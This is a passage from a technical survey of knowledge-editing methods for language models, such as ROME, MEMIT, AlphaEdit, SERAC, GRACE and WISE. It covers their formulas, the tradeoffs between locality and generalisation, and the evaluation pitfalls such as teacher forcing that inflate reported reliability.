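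The model's longer texts showed a side effect that these scores don't measure. After ROME changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, GPT-2 XL wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine, a made-up detail that fit the new field but was not part of the edit.

### MEMIT: many facts at once

ROME's condition covers a single new pair. For many corrections at once, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced the strict condition with a second error term. Their method, MEMIT, puts the new keys in a matrix $K_1$ and the desired values in $V_1$, and minimises the error on old and new pairs together:

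$$\min_{\Delta W}\; \|(W + \Delta W)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|(W + \Delta W)K_0 - V_0\|^2.$$

Setting the derivative to zero and using the equation that $W$ already satisfies gives

$$\Delta W = R K_1^\top (C_0 + K_1K_1^\top)^{-1}, \qquad R = V_1 - WK_1.$$

Each column of $R$ is one correction. MALMEN's formula has the same form, but with a multiple of the identity matrix where MEMIT has $C_0$, so MALMEN penalises all large changes equally. MEMIT penalises changes according to how much they disturb existing keys. It sets $C_0$ to the average of $kk^\top$ over a sample of text, multiplied by $\lambda$, typically 15,000. In effect, this assumes that the layer already holds 15,000 ordinary pairs. A larger $\lambda$ protects old knowledge better but makes the new facts harder to write.

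The formula also shows when two corrections interfere. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Capacity Allocation at the Source*, consider two facts with corrections $r_a$ and $r_b$, each of which would change the weights by $r_a u_a^\top$ or $r_b u_b^\top$ if made alone, where $u_a$ and $u_b$ are the adjusted keys. The overlap between the two weight changes is

$$(r_a \cdot r_b)\,(u_a \cdot u_b).$$

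Two corrections do not interfere with each other if either the corrections or their adjusted keys are at right angles. Chen and colleagues therefore add a penalty that pushes most entries of each correction towards zero, so that different corrections are less likely to use the same entries.

MEMIT also spreads each correction over several layers. In GPT-J, it edits layers 3 to 8, the range identified by causal tracing. It first finds the hidden state that layer 8 should produce. It then edits layer 3 to make a sixth of the required change, runs the model again, edits layer 4 to make a fifth of what remains, and continues until layer 8 makes the rest. Using several small weight changes is meant to do less harm than one large change.

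Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to write 10,000 CounterFact statements into GPT-J. The new answer became more probable than the old one on 98.9 per cent of the edited statements and 88.6 per cent of the rephrasings, while the score on neighbouring subjects fell from 83.5 to 73.7 per cent. When they instead applied ROME 10,000 times in a row, all three scores were about 50 per cent, which is chance level. With only a few edits, ROME did better than MEMIT on rephrasings and slightly worse on neighbouring subjects, probably because it fits the new value exactly.

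Spreading the change across layers may be less useful than it looked. In *Rethinking Residual Distribution in Locate-then-Edit Model Editing*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) replaced one layer's output at a time with the value that MEMIT assigns to it. Only the last layer's value reliably produced the new answer, and the first layer's raised that answer's probability by less than 0.1. This is partly expected, since the first layer is meant to supply only a fraction of the change. But its value also pointed in a rather different direction from the one gradient descent found for that layer directly. Editing only the first and last layers of the range, each with its own target, improved the results of four editing methods by an average of 36 per cent.

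### AlphaEdit: using only the free directions

MEMIT balances storing new facts against preserving old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, try to avoid this tradeoff by allowing only changes that preserve the outputs for existing keys. If no existing key has a component in some direction, changing the table's response to that direction leaves those outputs the same.

To find these directions, Fang and colleagues compute $C$ from 100,000 facts taken from Wikipedia and split it into eigenvectors. These are directions at right angles to one another, each with an eigenvalue that measures how much the existing keys use it. The free directions would be those with an eigenvalue of zero, but real eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so AlphaEdit accepts any below 0.01. A projection matrix $P$ then removes everything else from the weight change. If the free directions really are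 unused,

$$(W + \Delta W P)K_0 = WK_0,$$

so the table returns the same values for all the existing keys in the sample. AlphaEdit no longer needs the error term for old knowledge. Instead, it minimises

$$\|(W + \Delta W P)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \|\Delta W P\|^2 + \|\Delta W P K_p\|^2,$$

where the second term keeps the change small and the third protects $K_p$, the keys of earlier edits. Since $P$ doesn't depend on the corrections, the developer has to compute it only once.

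After 2,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Llama 3, AlphaEdit scored 98.9 per cent on the edited statements and 94.2 per cent on rephrasings, while MEMIT scored about 65 per cent on both. On GPT-J, however, MEMIT scored 98.6 and 95.5 per cent in the same test. AlphaEdit's protection was far from complete, as Llama 3's score on neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5 to 67.9 per cent, although MEMIT lowered it further, to 51.6. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the keys in the Wikipedia sample, and it is approximate even for those because of the cut-off.

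The free directions can also run out. In Liang, Lin and colleagues' *MuEdit* (2026), a developer edits one model for several purposes in turn, such as factual knowledge, safety and other languages. Each purpose adds keys to protect, and a new edit may use only the directions that all the purposes leave free, which can be far fewer than any one purpose leaves free. If too few remain, MuEdit stops protecting some directions to make room for the edit, which gives up part of the guarantee.

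### One objective behind all three

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes ROME and MEMIT as two versions of the same aim, to store the new pair and preserve the old ones. ROME treats the new pair as a strict condition, and MEMIT treats it as an error to keep small. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, bring in AlphaEdit by giving each error its own coefficient:

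$$\lambda_1\|(W + \Delta W)K_1 - V_1\|^2 + \lambda_2\|(W + \Delta W)K_0 - V_0\|^2.$$

Only the ratio $\mu = \lambda_2/\lambda_1$ affects the solution. For one correction $r = v_* - Wk$, the best weight change is

$$\Delta W = \frac{r\,(C^{-1}k)^\top}{\mu + k^\top C^{-1}k}.$$

As $\lambda_1$ grows without limit, $\mu$ goes to zero and the formula becomes ROME's. MEMIT uses a value in between. As $\lambda_2$ grows without limit, preserving the old pairs takes priority over everything else, as in AlphaEdit.

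However, the formula doesn't give AlphaEdit directly. When existing keys use every direction at least a little, a very large $\mu$ shrinks the weight change to zero, so the edit has no effect. Liu and colleagues assume in their derivation that existing keys leave some directions completely unused, and AlphaEdit creates such directions by rounding small eigenvalues down to zero.

The worked example shows the difference. Its matrix $C = I + 9k_2k_2^\top$ has an eigenvalue of 10 along $k_2$ and 1 along $(0.8, -0.6)$. We assume that AlphaEdit's cut-off lies between these eigenvalues, so it treats the second direction as free, and we ignore its penalty on the size of the change.

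| Method | Share of the correction that $k$ receives | Share that leaks to $k_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| No weighting ($C = I$) | 100% | 60% |
| ROME | 100% | 8.9% |
| MEMIT's objective with $\mu = 1$ | 40% | 3.6% |
| AlphaEdit | 100% | 0% |

For a single correction, raising $\mu$ only makes ROME's change smaller, which shrinks both the edit and the leak. AlphaEdit also changes the direction of the update, which removes the leak to $k_2$ entirely. But a key along the supposedly free direction now shifts by 1.25 times the correction, slightly more than with ROME. MEMIT loses much less of a correction in practice than in this example, probably because real keys have thousands of entries, so a new key has more room to differ from the rest.

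All these formulas give the best single update for a given set of pairs, but applying them repeatedly is riskier. Liu and colleagues edited Llama 3 one fact at a time and found that both MEMIT and AlphaEdit failed after about 2,000 edits, which they attribute to accumulated weight changes.

### Does it matter where the fact is?

Locate-then-edit methods use averages over many facts to choose which layers of a model to edit. They then edit those same layers for every fact, rather than locating each fact separately as their name suggests. ROME, for example, always edits layer 6 of GPT-J, whatever the subject.

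In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit to a fact will work. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J knew. Many appeared to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT edit, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20. They then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine layers, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the greatest possible rise.

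Edits to layer 6 worked no better for facts that tracing placed near that layer. The correlation between tracing results and edit scores there was slightly negative, at −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the edits, the choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in scores. Tracing results alone explained 1.6 per cent, and adding them to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8 per cent.

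The 94.7 per cent is less informative than it looks. ROME's average score was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last, where editing works badly. Most of the variation must therefore come from the last layer, which leaves little variation for tracing to predict at the others. But Hase and colleagues got much the same result when they scored rephrasings and neighbouring subjects, and when they used other editing methods, a second model and a second set of facts.

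They also tried tasks closer to tracing, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. Tracing helped most when the task was to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject's name, which is almost what tracing itself measures. Even then, it explained only about 3 per cent more of the variation than the choice of layer did.

A likely reason is that each layer adds its output to a running total. A large enough addition at one layer can outweigh what other layers contribute, wherever the original fact came from. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any of the middle feed-forward layers could store any fact. This also fits Li and colleagues' finding that when they computed a separate target for each layer in MEMIT's range, every one of those layers could produce the new answer.

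Supporters of causal tracing can still claim that it shows how information flows through the model. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. It also pointed to the feed-forward layers, and Meng and colleagues found that editing late attention layers mostly made the model repeat the new answer without generalising. Hase and colleagues accept these points, though they note that nobody has checked fact by fact whether tracing predicts the best token. But a successful edit doesn't prove that the fact was stored at that layer, since edits also succeed at layers where tracing finds little. The evidence comes from two models with at most 6 billion weights and from short English statements, so larger models could behave differently.

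### Facts that share a subject

Because the key represents the subject, an edit works in only one direction. A developer who edits "The prime minister of the UK is" to end in "Andy Burnham" stores the new name under the key for the UK. The prompt "Andy Burnham is the prime minister of" produces the key for Burnham instead. The first edit didn't change the value stored under that key, so this prompt needs a separate edit.

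Correcting several facts about one subject causes a different problem. In September 2022, for example, the UK got a new prime minister and a new monarch in the same week. ROME and MEMIT compute the key from the subject's name with random text in front of it, so both corrections have the same key but need different values. A table can return only one value for a key. MEMIT's least-squares formula pulls the result toward the average of the two values, and the model may then produce neither name.

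A 2025 method called MEMIT-Merge looks for a single value from which the model can produce both answers. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Covariance Trap* that this works when the prompt has the same form as the edited statement but often fails when a user asks a question or gives an instruction. They measured how much random noise they could add to the new value before accuracy fell below a threshold such as 90 per cent, using 200 cases in Qwen2.5, a model with 7 billion weights. The limit averaged 92.9 after an edit to one fact, but only 23.3 after a merged edit to several. Switching from a statement to a question or an instruction moved the layer's output by about 26.1, which is above the limit for a merged edit but well below the limit for a single fact.

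Liu and colleagues partly blame the weighting by $C^{-1}$, which protects other facts. In the worked example, suppose a rephrased question produces the key $(0.9, 0.44)$, which is close to $k$ but leans towards $k_2$. It would receive 90 per cent of the correction without the weighting, but it receives only 62 per cent with ROME's weighting, which suppresses anything that resembles $k_2$, including part of a legitimate rephrasing. When Liu and colleagues replaced $C$ with the identity matrix, the shift in Qwen2.5 fell from 26.1 to 17.4, back within the tolerated range.

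The paper that introduces RoSE argues that the weighting is unnecessary because keys for different subjects are already almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.04. But keys for closely related subjects may overlap much more than this average, and small overlaps add up over thousands of edits. The comparison between 26.1 and 23.3 is also rough, since one number measures a shift in a particular direction and the other measures random noise. RoSE uses the identity matrix and computes each new value from several kinds of prompt, so that the value depends less on the wording of one statement.

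## Can a correction be stored outside the model's weights?

A developer can also leave the model as it is and keep the corrections beside it. When a question arrives, the system looks for a stored correction that applies. If it finds one, it uses the correction to produce the answer. Otherwise the original model answers as usual. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale*, describe a system of this kind, SERAC, as

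$$\tilde f(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) < 0.5 \\ h(z^*, x) & \text{if } g(z^*, x) \ge 0.5. \end{cases}$$

Here $f$ is the original model and $z^*$ is the stored correction that best matches the question $x$. The function $g$ estimates the probability that this correction applies, and $h$ produces the corrected answer.

With SERAC, adding corrections one after another gives the same result as adding them all at once, because each is a separate entry in a list. Deleting an entry undoes the correction. The original weights never change, so damage can't build up in them as it does when weights are edited repeatedly. But the system can still give wrong answers to unrelated questions if $g$ applies a correction where it shouldn't.

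### Deciding when a correction applies

A correction's scope is the set of questions whose answers it should change. Suppose Ana Ruiz replaces Tom Berg as chief executive of Halden, an invented company, and the developer stores the question "Who is the chief executive of Halden?" with the answer "Ana Ruiz". The scope includes "Who runs Halden?", even though it is worded differently, but excludes "Who is the chairman of Halden?" and "Who was the chief executive of Halden in 2019?", which look much more like the stored question.

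SERAC uses separate networks for $g$ and $h$, so Mitchell and colleagues could count each network's errors. On questions that required some reasoning from the correction, $h$ answered correctly 98.7 per cent of the time when given the right correction, but $g$ classified only 85.5 per cent of these questions as in scope. In a fact-checking test, $g$ wrongly applied a correction to 29 per cent of the claims that resembled it but lay outside its scope. For example, one correction concerned American football teams that reached the Super Bowl between 1995 and 2018, and the similar claim covered 1995 to 2017. In both tests, deciding whether to use a correction was harder than producing the answer.

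### Extra neurons

Transformer-Patcher, the method of Huang and colleagues, barely counts as storage outside the weights. It keeps all the existing weights fixed but adds one neuron to the last feed-forward layer for every wrong token. The layer's output becomes

$$\mathrm{FFN}_p(q) = \mathrm{FFN}(q) + a_p v_p, \qquad a_p = \mathrm{Act}(q \cdot k_p + b_p),$$

where $k_p$, $v_p$ and $b_p$ are the new neuron's key, value and offset. If $q \cdot k_p + b_p$ is well below zero, the neuron adds almost nothing. The scope of the correction is therefore everything on one side of a flat boundary in the space of inputs.

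Training sets this boundary with two losses. One raises the neuron's activation on the corrected input, and the other, the memory loss, lowers it on 40,000 inputs saved from other examples. Huang and colleagues tested this on BART, making about 139 corrections in each run. The final model still gave 99 per cent of the corrected answers and kept 99.6 per cent of its test accuracy. Its success rate on rephrased questions was 82 per cent. Without the memory loss, that rate rose to 94 per cent, but the neurons responded to so many other questions that the model kept only 15 per cent of its test accuracy.

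The saved inputs are a random sample, so few of them closely resemble a correction. This may be why Transformer-Patcher did much worse on closely related questions than on distant ones in Yao and colleagues' locality tests.

*ALOE* (Li, Xu and Xu, 2026) also adds a gated output to one layer for each correction, but trains the gate on harder examples, namely rephrasings and other questions about the same subject, such as where Halden has its headquarters. It then sets a threshold for each gate that keeps it closed on the out-of-scope examples. In tests on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights and up to 1,301 corrections, ALOE scored at least 95.5 per cent on the corrected questions and 98.1 per cent on locality, but only 22 to 47 per cent on rephrasings. On a scale from 0 (closed) to 1 (fully open), the gates in Llama 3.1 opened to an average of 0.86 for the original questions and 0.06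 for rephrasings. This was mainly because the gates failed to detect most rephrasings, even before the thresholds were applied. Removing the thresholds improved the score on rephrasings only slightly and lowered locality by 96.5 points.

### Stored activations with a radius

GRACE, which Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Aging with GRACE*, adds a codebook to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state that entered the layer when the model got a question wrong. The value is a replacement for the layer's output, which gradient descent adjusts until the model gives the right answer. For a new question, GRACE finds the key nearest to the hidden state entering the layer and uses that entry's value if the distance is less than its radius. Otherwise the layer works as normal.

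When a new correction arrives, GRACE compares it with the nearest existing key. If that key is far away, GRACE creates a new entry with a standard radius. If the key is close and has the same answer, GRACE widens the key's radius to include the new question. If the key is close but has a different answer, GRACE creates a new entry and sets both radii to half the distance between the two keys.

The Halden correction illustrates these rules. Suppose the standard radius is 1 and the hidden states lie on a plane, with the stored question at $(0, 0)$. "Who runs Halden?" is at $(0, 0.8)$. "Who is the chairman of Halden?" is at $(0.6, 0)$, slightly closer because it shares more words with the stored question. The chairman is Lena Moe, and the original model answers this question correctly.

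| Corrections so far | "Who is the chief executive of Halden?" | "Who runs Halden?" | "Who is the chairman of Halden?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Ruiz | Ruiz | Ruiz (wrong) |
| Chief executive, chairman | Ruiz | Berg (wrong) | Moe |
| Chief executive, chairman, rephrasing | Ruiz | Ruiz | Moe |

The first correction also covers the rephrasing, but it introduces an error about the chairman. When someone corrects that error, both radii shrink to 0.3. The rephrasing then falls outside the first radius, so the original model gives its outdated answer. Submitting the rephrasing as another correction widens the first radius to 1.3. All three answers are now right, but any other question within that distance of the first key also gets the answer "Ruiz" unless another key is closer.

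In 2022, GRACE handled many corrections in a row much better than other methods did. Hartvigsen and colleagues used it to make 1,000 corrections to a version of T5 with 60 million weights. The model's F1 score rose from 31 to 96 on the corrected questions and fell from 72 to 69 on the original test. Fine-tuning scored 82 on the corrected questions and 56 on the original test, and MEND scored 27 and 25. GRACE needed 137 keys for the 1,000 corrections, because many had the same answer and lay close together.

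GRACE did worse in a second test, on classifying US Supreme Court cases by topic. Accuracy on older cases fell from 99 to 81 per cent after 381 corrections. GRACE doesn't change any weights, so its stored values must have overridden correct answers.

Later work found that GRACE handles rephrasings poorly in GPT-type models. In *WISE*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) made 15 corrections to Llama 2 and saw the radii shrink quickly, much as in the Halden example. Starting with radii as large as 500 didn't help. They suggest that the hidden state at the last token, which GRACE uses as the key in these models, is a poor measure of what a question means. A rephrasing may then be no closer to the key than an unrelated question. The hidden states of T5's encoder, which reads the whole question before the model starts to answer, seem to capture meaning better.

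### A second copy of some weights

WISE, the method that Wang and colleagues propose instead, copies one table of weights from a feed-forward layer and writes all the corrections into the copy. For each input, a router decides whether the layer should use the original table $W$ or the copy $W'$. It computes

$$\Delta(x) = \|a(x)\,(W' - W)\|,$$

where $a(x)$ is the list of numbers that enters the table. This measures how differently the two tables would respond. The router chooses the copy if $\Delta(x)$ is larger than the smallest value it recorded for any correction. During editing, an extra loss pushes $\Delta$ above 20 for corrected questions and below 5 for unrelated ones.

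After 1,000 corrections to Llama 2, WISE scored 77 per cent on the corrected questions and 72 per cent on rephrasings of them, while GRACE scored 93 per cent and 8 per cent. WISE scored lower on the corrected questions because its corrections share the same weights. Without the extra loss, its score on those questions rose to 84 per cent, but locality fell from 100 to 72 per cent.

The perfect locality score came from an easy test. The unrelated questions came from web searches, such as who wins football's Golden Boot after a tie, and the router could easily tell them apart from the corrections. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) reports that when a model edited with WISE wrote out its own answers, only about 30 per cent of tokens went through the correct table.

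One copy can hold a limited number of corrections, so WISE can keep several copies and use the one with the largest $\Delta$. With 3,000 corrections, it chose the right copy only about 60 per cent of the time, because similar corrections produced a strong response in several copies. Training each new copy to stay inactive on a sample of earlier corrections raised the share of correct choices to 88 per cent.

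### A classifier and a small second model

SERAC stores corrections as text and doesn't need access to the original model's internals. Its scope classifier, $g$, compares each correction with the incoming question, and a small second model, $h$, uses the best match to answer the question. The developer trains $g$ on correction-question pairs labelled by whether the correction applies, and trains $h$ to answer in-scope questions.

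In their main experiment, Mitchell and colleagues applied ten corrections at a time to T5-large for the question tests and to BERT for fact-checking. The table shows the percentage of in-scope questions that each method answered correctly.

| Test | MEND | Lookup by hidden state | Correction in the original model's prompt | SERAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with simple rephrasings | 82.3 | 94.4 | 48.7 | 98.6 |
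| Questions that need reasoning | 47.8 | 51.5 | 27.8 | 91.3 |
| Fact-checking | 59.8 | 56.5 | 62.7 | 87.7 |

The lookup method returns the stored answer whenever a question's hidden state is close enough to that of the correction, much like GRACE with a fixed radius. It did well on simple rephrasings but couldn't adapt its answer to a question such as "True or false: Theresa May is the UK PM". SERAC could, because $h$ takes both the correction and the question as input. SERAC changed 0.9 per cent of out-of-scope answers in the first test, 2.8 per cent in the second and 5.1 per cent in the third.

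The design of the classifier mattered most for fact-checking. A fast version converts each text separately into a list of numbers and compares the lists. It changed 25 per cent of the outputs it should have left alone, while a slower version that processes both texts together changed 7 per cent. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that separate lists may not capture small differences, such as that between 105,000 and 111,000 coronavirus deaths.

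SERAC's second model also limits it. For questions, this model was T5-small, which has far fewer weights than T5-large and so stores much less knowledge. If the correction names Ruiz as head of Halden and a user asks where the head of Halden studied, the small model has to supply where Ruiz studied. This probably contributes to SERAC's poor portability in Yao and colleagues' tests.

### Patches in plain language

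A correction can also be a rule. Murty, Manning and colleagues (2022), in *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches*, correct a model that judges whether restaurant reviews are positive. Their patches have the form "if condition, then consequence", for example "If food is described as bomb, then food is good". This should apply to a review that calls the tacos "the bomb", but not to a report of an actual bomb on the premises. For a patch with condition $c$ and consequence $q$, the new output is

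$$g(x, c)\,I(x, q) + [1 - g(x, c)]\,f(x),$$

where $g$ is the probability that the condition is true of the review $x$, and $I$ is the prediction of a part of the network that reads the review together with the consequence. SERAC switches completely from one model to the other, whereas this formula mixes the two predictions. If $g$ is 0.7, the patched prediction gets 70 per cent of the weight.

The developer trains $g$ and $I$ once, on artificial examples, and can then write new patches without more training. Many of these examples contain made-up words such as "wug", whose meaning changes from one example to the next. The network can't learn a fixed meaning for "wug", so it has to use the patch.

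Murty and colleagues tested patches such as "if food is good, then label is positive" on real reviews whose opinions of the food and the service differed. Where a patch applied, the model gave the requested label 79.6 per cent of the time, up from 53.5 per cent without patches. Where it didn't apply, 99.4 per cent of the predictions stayed the same. Fine-tuning required up to 100 labelled examples to match the results of one to seven patches. But the model only had to choose between two labels, which is much easier than writing an answer.

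### Retrieved text in the prompt

The simplest design puts the correction into the original model's input and lets that model write the answer. It did badly in the SERAC experiment because T5-large often failed to use the added text. Larger and newer models are much better at this. He and colleagues rely on it in Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), which has no second model and needs no training:

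1. A retriever compares the question with all the stored sentences and picks out the closest ones.
2. The language model judges whether any of them is relevant to the question.
3. If so, the model answers with the relevant text in its prompt. If not, it answers the question alone.

*Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) uses Contriever as its retriever. Contriever is a separate network that turns each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists.

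For Halden, the developer would store a sentence such as "Ana Ruiz has been chief executive of Halden since 1 March 2026". If a user asks "Who runs Halden?", the retriever should find the sentence, the model should accept it as relevant, and the answer should be Ruiz. "Who is the chairman of Halden?" will probably bring up the same sentence, but the model should reject it and answer "Lena Moe" from its weights. Even if the model wrongly accepts the sentence, it can still answer correctly, because the sentence names a different post. GRACE can't recover from the same mistake, because its value was trained to produce one particular answer. The date also helps with the question about 2019, because without it the model couldn't tell whether Ruiz was already in charge then.

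It is still important to check whether a stored correction is relevant to the question. LightEdit, the method introduced in *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (Jung, Lee and Lim, 2026), uses a small trained classifier for this. After 1,000 corrections to Llama 3, the model kept 99.7 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions. When the classifier was removed and all the retrieved facts were put in the prompt, it kept only 46.1 per cent. Irrelevant facts in the prompt can evidently change a model's answers.

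### When the stored text contradicts the weights

A model may still answer "Tom Berg" when its prompt includes the fact that Ana Ruiz runs Halden, because thousands of training documents named Berg. LightEdit tries to prevent this by lowering the probability of the old answer's first token. It identifies the old answer by checking what the model would output without the stored text. Making "Tom" less likely as the first word makes "Ana" more likely, and the model then usually generates the rest of her name.

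On zsRE, this raised Llama 3's accuracy on corrected questions from 89.8 to 95.4 per cent. But suppression at two and a half times the best setting reduced accuracy to 86.9 per cent, lower than with no suppression. Jung and colleagues note that other models and subjects may need a different setting, which a developer would have to find by testing.

### Time and storage

Most of these designs slow the model down even on questions that no correction affects, which are the great majority. GRACE made a small T5 model take 1.32 times as long to answer. WISE added about 3 per cent with one copy of the weights and 7 per cent with several copies after 3,000 corrections. SERAC's fast classifier raised the time for an out-of-scope question from 87 to 92 milliseconds, while in-scope questions in the same test took 31 milliseconds because the small second model answered them. The slower classifier, which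 fact-checking required, raised the time from 7 to 19 milliseconds. SCR must run the large model an extra time to judge relevance. But storing a new sentence takes almost no time, while AlphaEdit took about 14 seconds per correction in Jung and colleagues' test.

The store also grows with each correction. SERAC uses about 3 kilobytes per correction, so a million corrections would take up about 3 gigabytes, which is small next to a large model. But the system has to search every entry for each question, and a larger store is more likely to contain an entry that resembles the question by accident. GRACE's codebook can stay small only when corrections share answers. When Hartvigsen and colleagues corrected 1,392 inaccurate sentences in biographies that the language model GPT-3 had written, GRACE needed 1,341 keys.

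After 2,308 corrections, Transformer-Patcher had made BART 4.5 per cent larger. Huang and colleagues suggest using the neurons it adds for quick repairs, then fine-tuning the model on all the collected mistakes and removing those neurons. Mitchell and colleagues similarly suggest training a copy of the original model to imitate the whole SERAC system, then emptying its store of corrections. Both proposals would limit the growth but bring back the risks of changing the weights.

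### Questions that need two facts

GRACE changes each answer in isolation. Hartvigsen and colleagues give the example of a model that outputs swine flu as the latest pandemic in the United States. Correcting this to COVID doesn't change the model's answer for the second-to-last pandemic, which should now be swine flu.

Retrieval can handle some of these questions, because the model can combine the text in its prompt with what it already knows. In one test case, He et al. change Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian and then ask for the currency of his country. The model gets Syria from the retrieved correction and the Syrian pound from its weights.

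Questions that depend on two stored corrections are harder. Suppose one correction records that Ruiz heads Halden and another that Ruiz has moved from Bergen to Oslo, and a user asks "Which city does the head of Halden live in?" SERAC uses only one correction per question, so it can't combine the two. A retriever that returns several sentences may still miss the one about Oslo, because the question doesn't mention Ruiz. The system would have to look up the head of Halden first and then search for Ruiz's home. This takes longer, and both searches have to succeed. If each search independently finds the right sentence 90 per cent of the time, both succeed only 81 per cent of the time.

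## Does an edited model really use the corrected fact?

Editing methods often score above 95 per cent on reliability, the share of corrected questions that the model gets right afterwards. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that the figure falls below 40 per cent when someone asks the same questions in the ordinary way. They built QAEdit, a collection of 19,249 questions from three existing general-knowledge sets. For each model they kept only the questions it got wrong, which left between 10,213 and 12,715. They then edited each right answer into a fresh copy of the model and asked the question again.

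The experiment tested six methods (MEND, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE, WISE and a form of fine-tuning called FT-M) on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights. The methods averaged 38.5 per cent on Llama 2, against about 96 per cent in earlier reports, and 38.9 per cent across all three models. Scores on Llama 2 ranged from 1.2 per cent for GRACE to 61.1 per cent for FT-M. The unedited models had failed all these questions, so most of the methods helped, but much less than the published scores suggest.

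Harder questions explain little of the gap, because average reliability also fell when Yang and colleagues applied their stricter test to the older datasets. It dropped from about 96 per cent to 43.8 per cent on zsRE and 55.7 per cent on CounterFact.

### Four ways the usual test helps the model

The usual test gives the model only the question, worded exactly as in the edit, while Yang and colleagues put task instructions before it. The usual test also cuts off the output at the length of the right answer, so anything the model would have added is not scored. It gives credit for each token that matches the right answer, whereas Yang and colleagues had another language model judge the whole answer.

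The remaining difference is teacher forcing, a technique from training in which the model receives the correct beginning of an answer and has to predict only the next token. If the right answer has tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\{\arg\max_v p_\theta(v \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{i-1}) = y_i\}.$$

The correct answer to "Who got the first Nobel Prize in physics?" is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen", which is three tokens if each word counts as one. If the edited model would begin its answer with "Albert", the test marks that word wrong, but then supplies "Wilhelm" and has the model predict the next word. "Conrad" is now easy to guess, and "Röntgen" is easy to guess after "Wilhelm Conrad". The model therefore scores two out of three, although a user would have read "Albert Einstein".

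Yang and colleagues examined each difference on Llama 3, which MEND can't edit, using 3,000 of the questions. Each row of the table adds one change to the row above it, and the scores are percentages.

| Test | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT | GRACE | WISE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual test | 100.0 | 98.5 | 96.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 |
| Instructions come before the question | 93.7 | 93.0 | 90.7 | 41.2 | 83.8 |
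| The model continues from its own words | 80.0 | 85.1 | 78.6 | 3.6 | 59.2 |
| Another model judges the answer | 75.1 | 78.3 | 70.4 | 0.3 | 48.2 |
| The model decides when to stop | 52.8 | 55.6 | 52.9 | 0.0 | 10.8 |

The last change matters so much because edited models often gave the right answer and then kept writing. One repeated Röntgen's full name many times. Another should have answered "April 1st" but wrote "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd". If the judge marked the repeated name as wrong, it was a little harsh, since a user would have found the right answer there, but the April output would mislead readers.

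GRACE had already lost nearly all of its score by then, probably because instructions placed before the question move its hidden state outside the stored radius. The size of each drop also depends on the order of the changes. Without the instructions, letting the model decide when to stop cut FT-M's score from 100 to 20.2 per cent, apparently because the model was no longer encouraged to give short answers.

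Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 corrections one after another. The six methods then averaged only 9.3 per cent across the three models. (The paper's text gives this as the average without FT-M, but its detailed results match that figure only when FT-M is included.) FT-M reached 40.5 per cent and the other five about 3 per cent. But FT-M's locality score was only about 9 per cent, meaning that the edits badly disrupted its answers to unrelated questions. Larger batches hurt FT-M but helped MEMIT, which did best with all 1,000 corrections made at once. On Llama 3, neither method reached 30 per cent at any batch size.

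Teacher forcing also inflates the scores of newer methods. Jung, Son and Lim (2026), in *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization*, made a long series of corrections with AlphaEdit. Llama 3.1 then scored 91.2 per cent with teacher forcing and 60.4 per cent when it wrote its own answers. Qwen2.5 scored 98.6 and 20.1 per cent, respectively.

### Writing an answer and choosing it

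An edited model may write the corrected answer without help and still not use it in another task. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026) call this surface compliance in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*. They corrected 1,000 zsRE facts in Llama 3 and then gave the model multiple-choice questions whose options were its original answer, the corrected answer and, in one version, "uncertain". In one case, the edited model wrote "DC Universe" when asked which fictional universe Superman belongs to, but picked its original answer, "New Gods", from the list.

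| Model | Right with teacher forcing | Writes the new answer | Chooses the new answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 45.7% | 18.1% | 33.7% |
| AlphaEdit | 96.2% | 78.0% | 79.4% |
| RLEdit | 93.6% | 72.5% | 41.9% |
| UltraEdit | 89.9% | 58.5% | 37.3% |

AlphaEdit's corrections carried over to the multiple-choice questions, while those of RLEdit and UltraEdit mostly did not. Gu and colleagues write that these two methods left the model choosing the new answer less often than before editing, though the percentages above show both choosing it slightly more often. RLEdit's result is odd because its edits had made the new answer about 3,500 times as probable as the old one on a typical question.

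The test doesn't directly measure what the model has stored, however, because choosing from a list is another kind of output and the list shows the model the old answer again. An edited model can also fail because it can no longer answer in the required format. Jung and colleagues found a likely case of this with their own method, GLIME, which combines each correction with training on good and bad answers to unrelated prompts. Without that extra training, the model still wrote 82.6 per cent of the corrected answers but got only 1.4 per cent of the multiple-choice questions right. Guessing among the four options would have given 25 per cent, so the model had probably stopped following the format. With the extra training, it got 63.3 per cent right.

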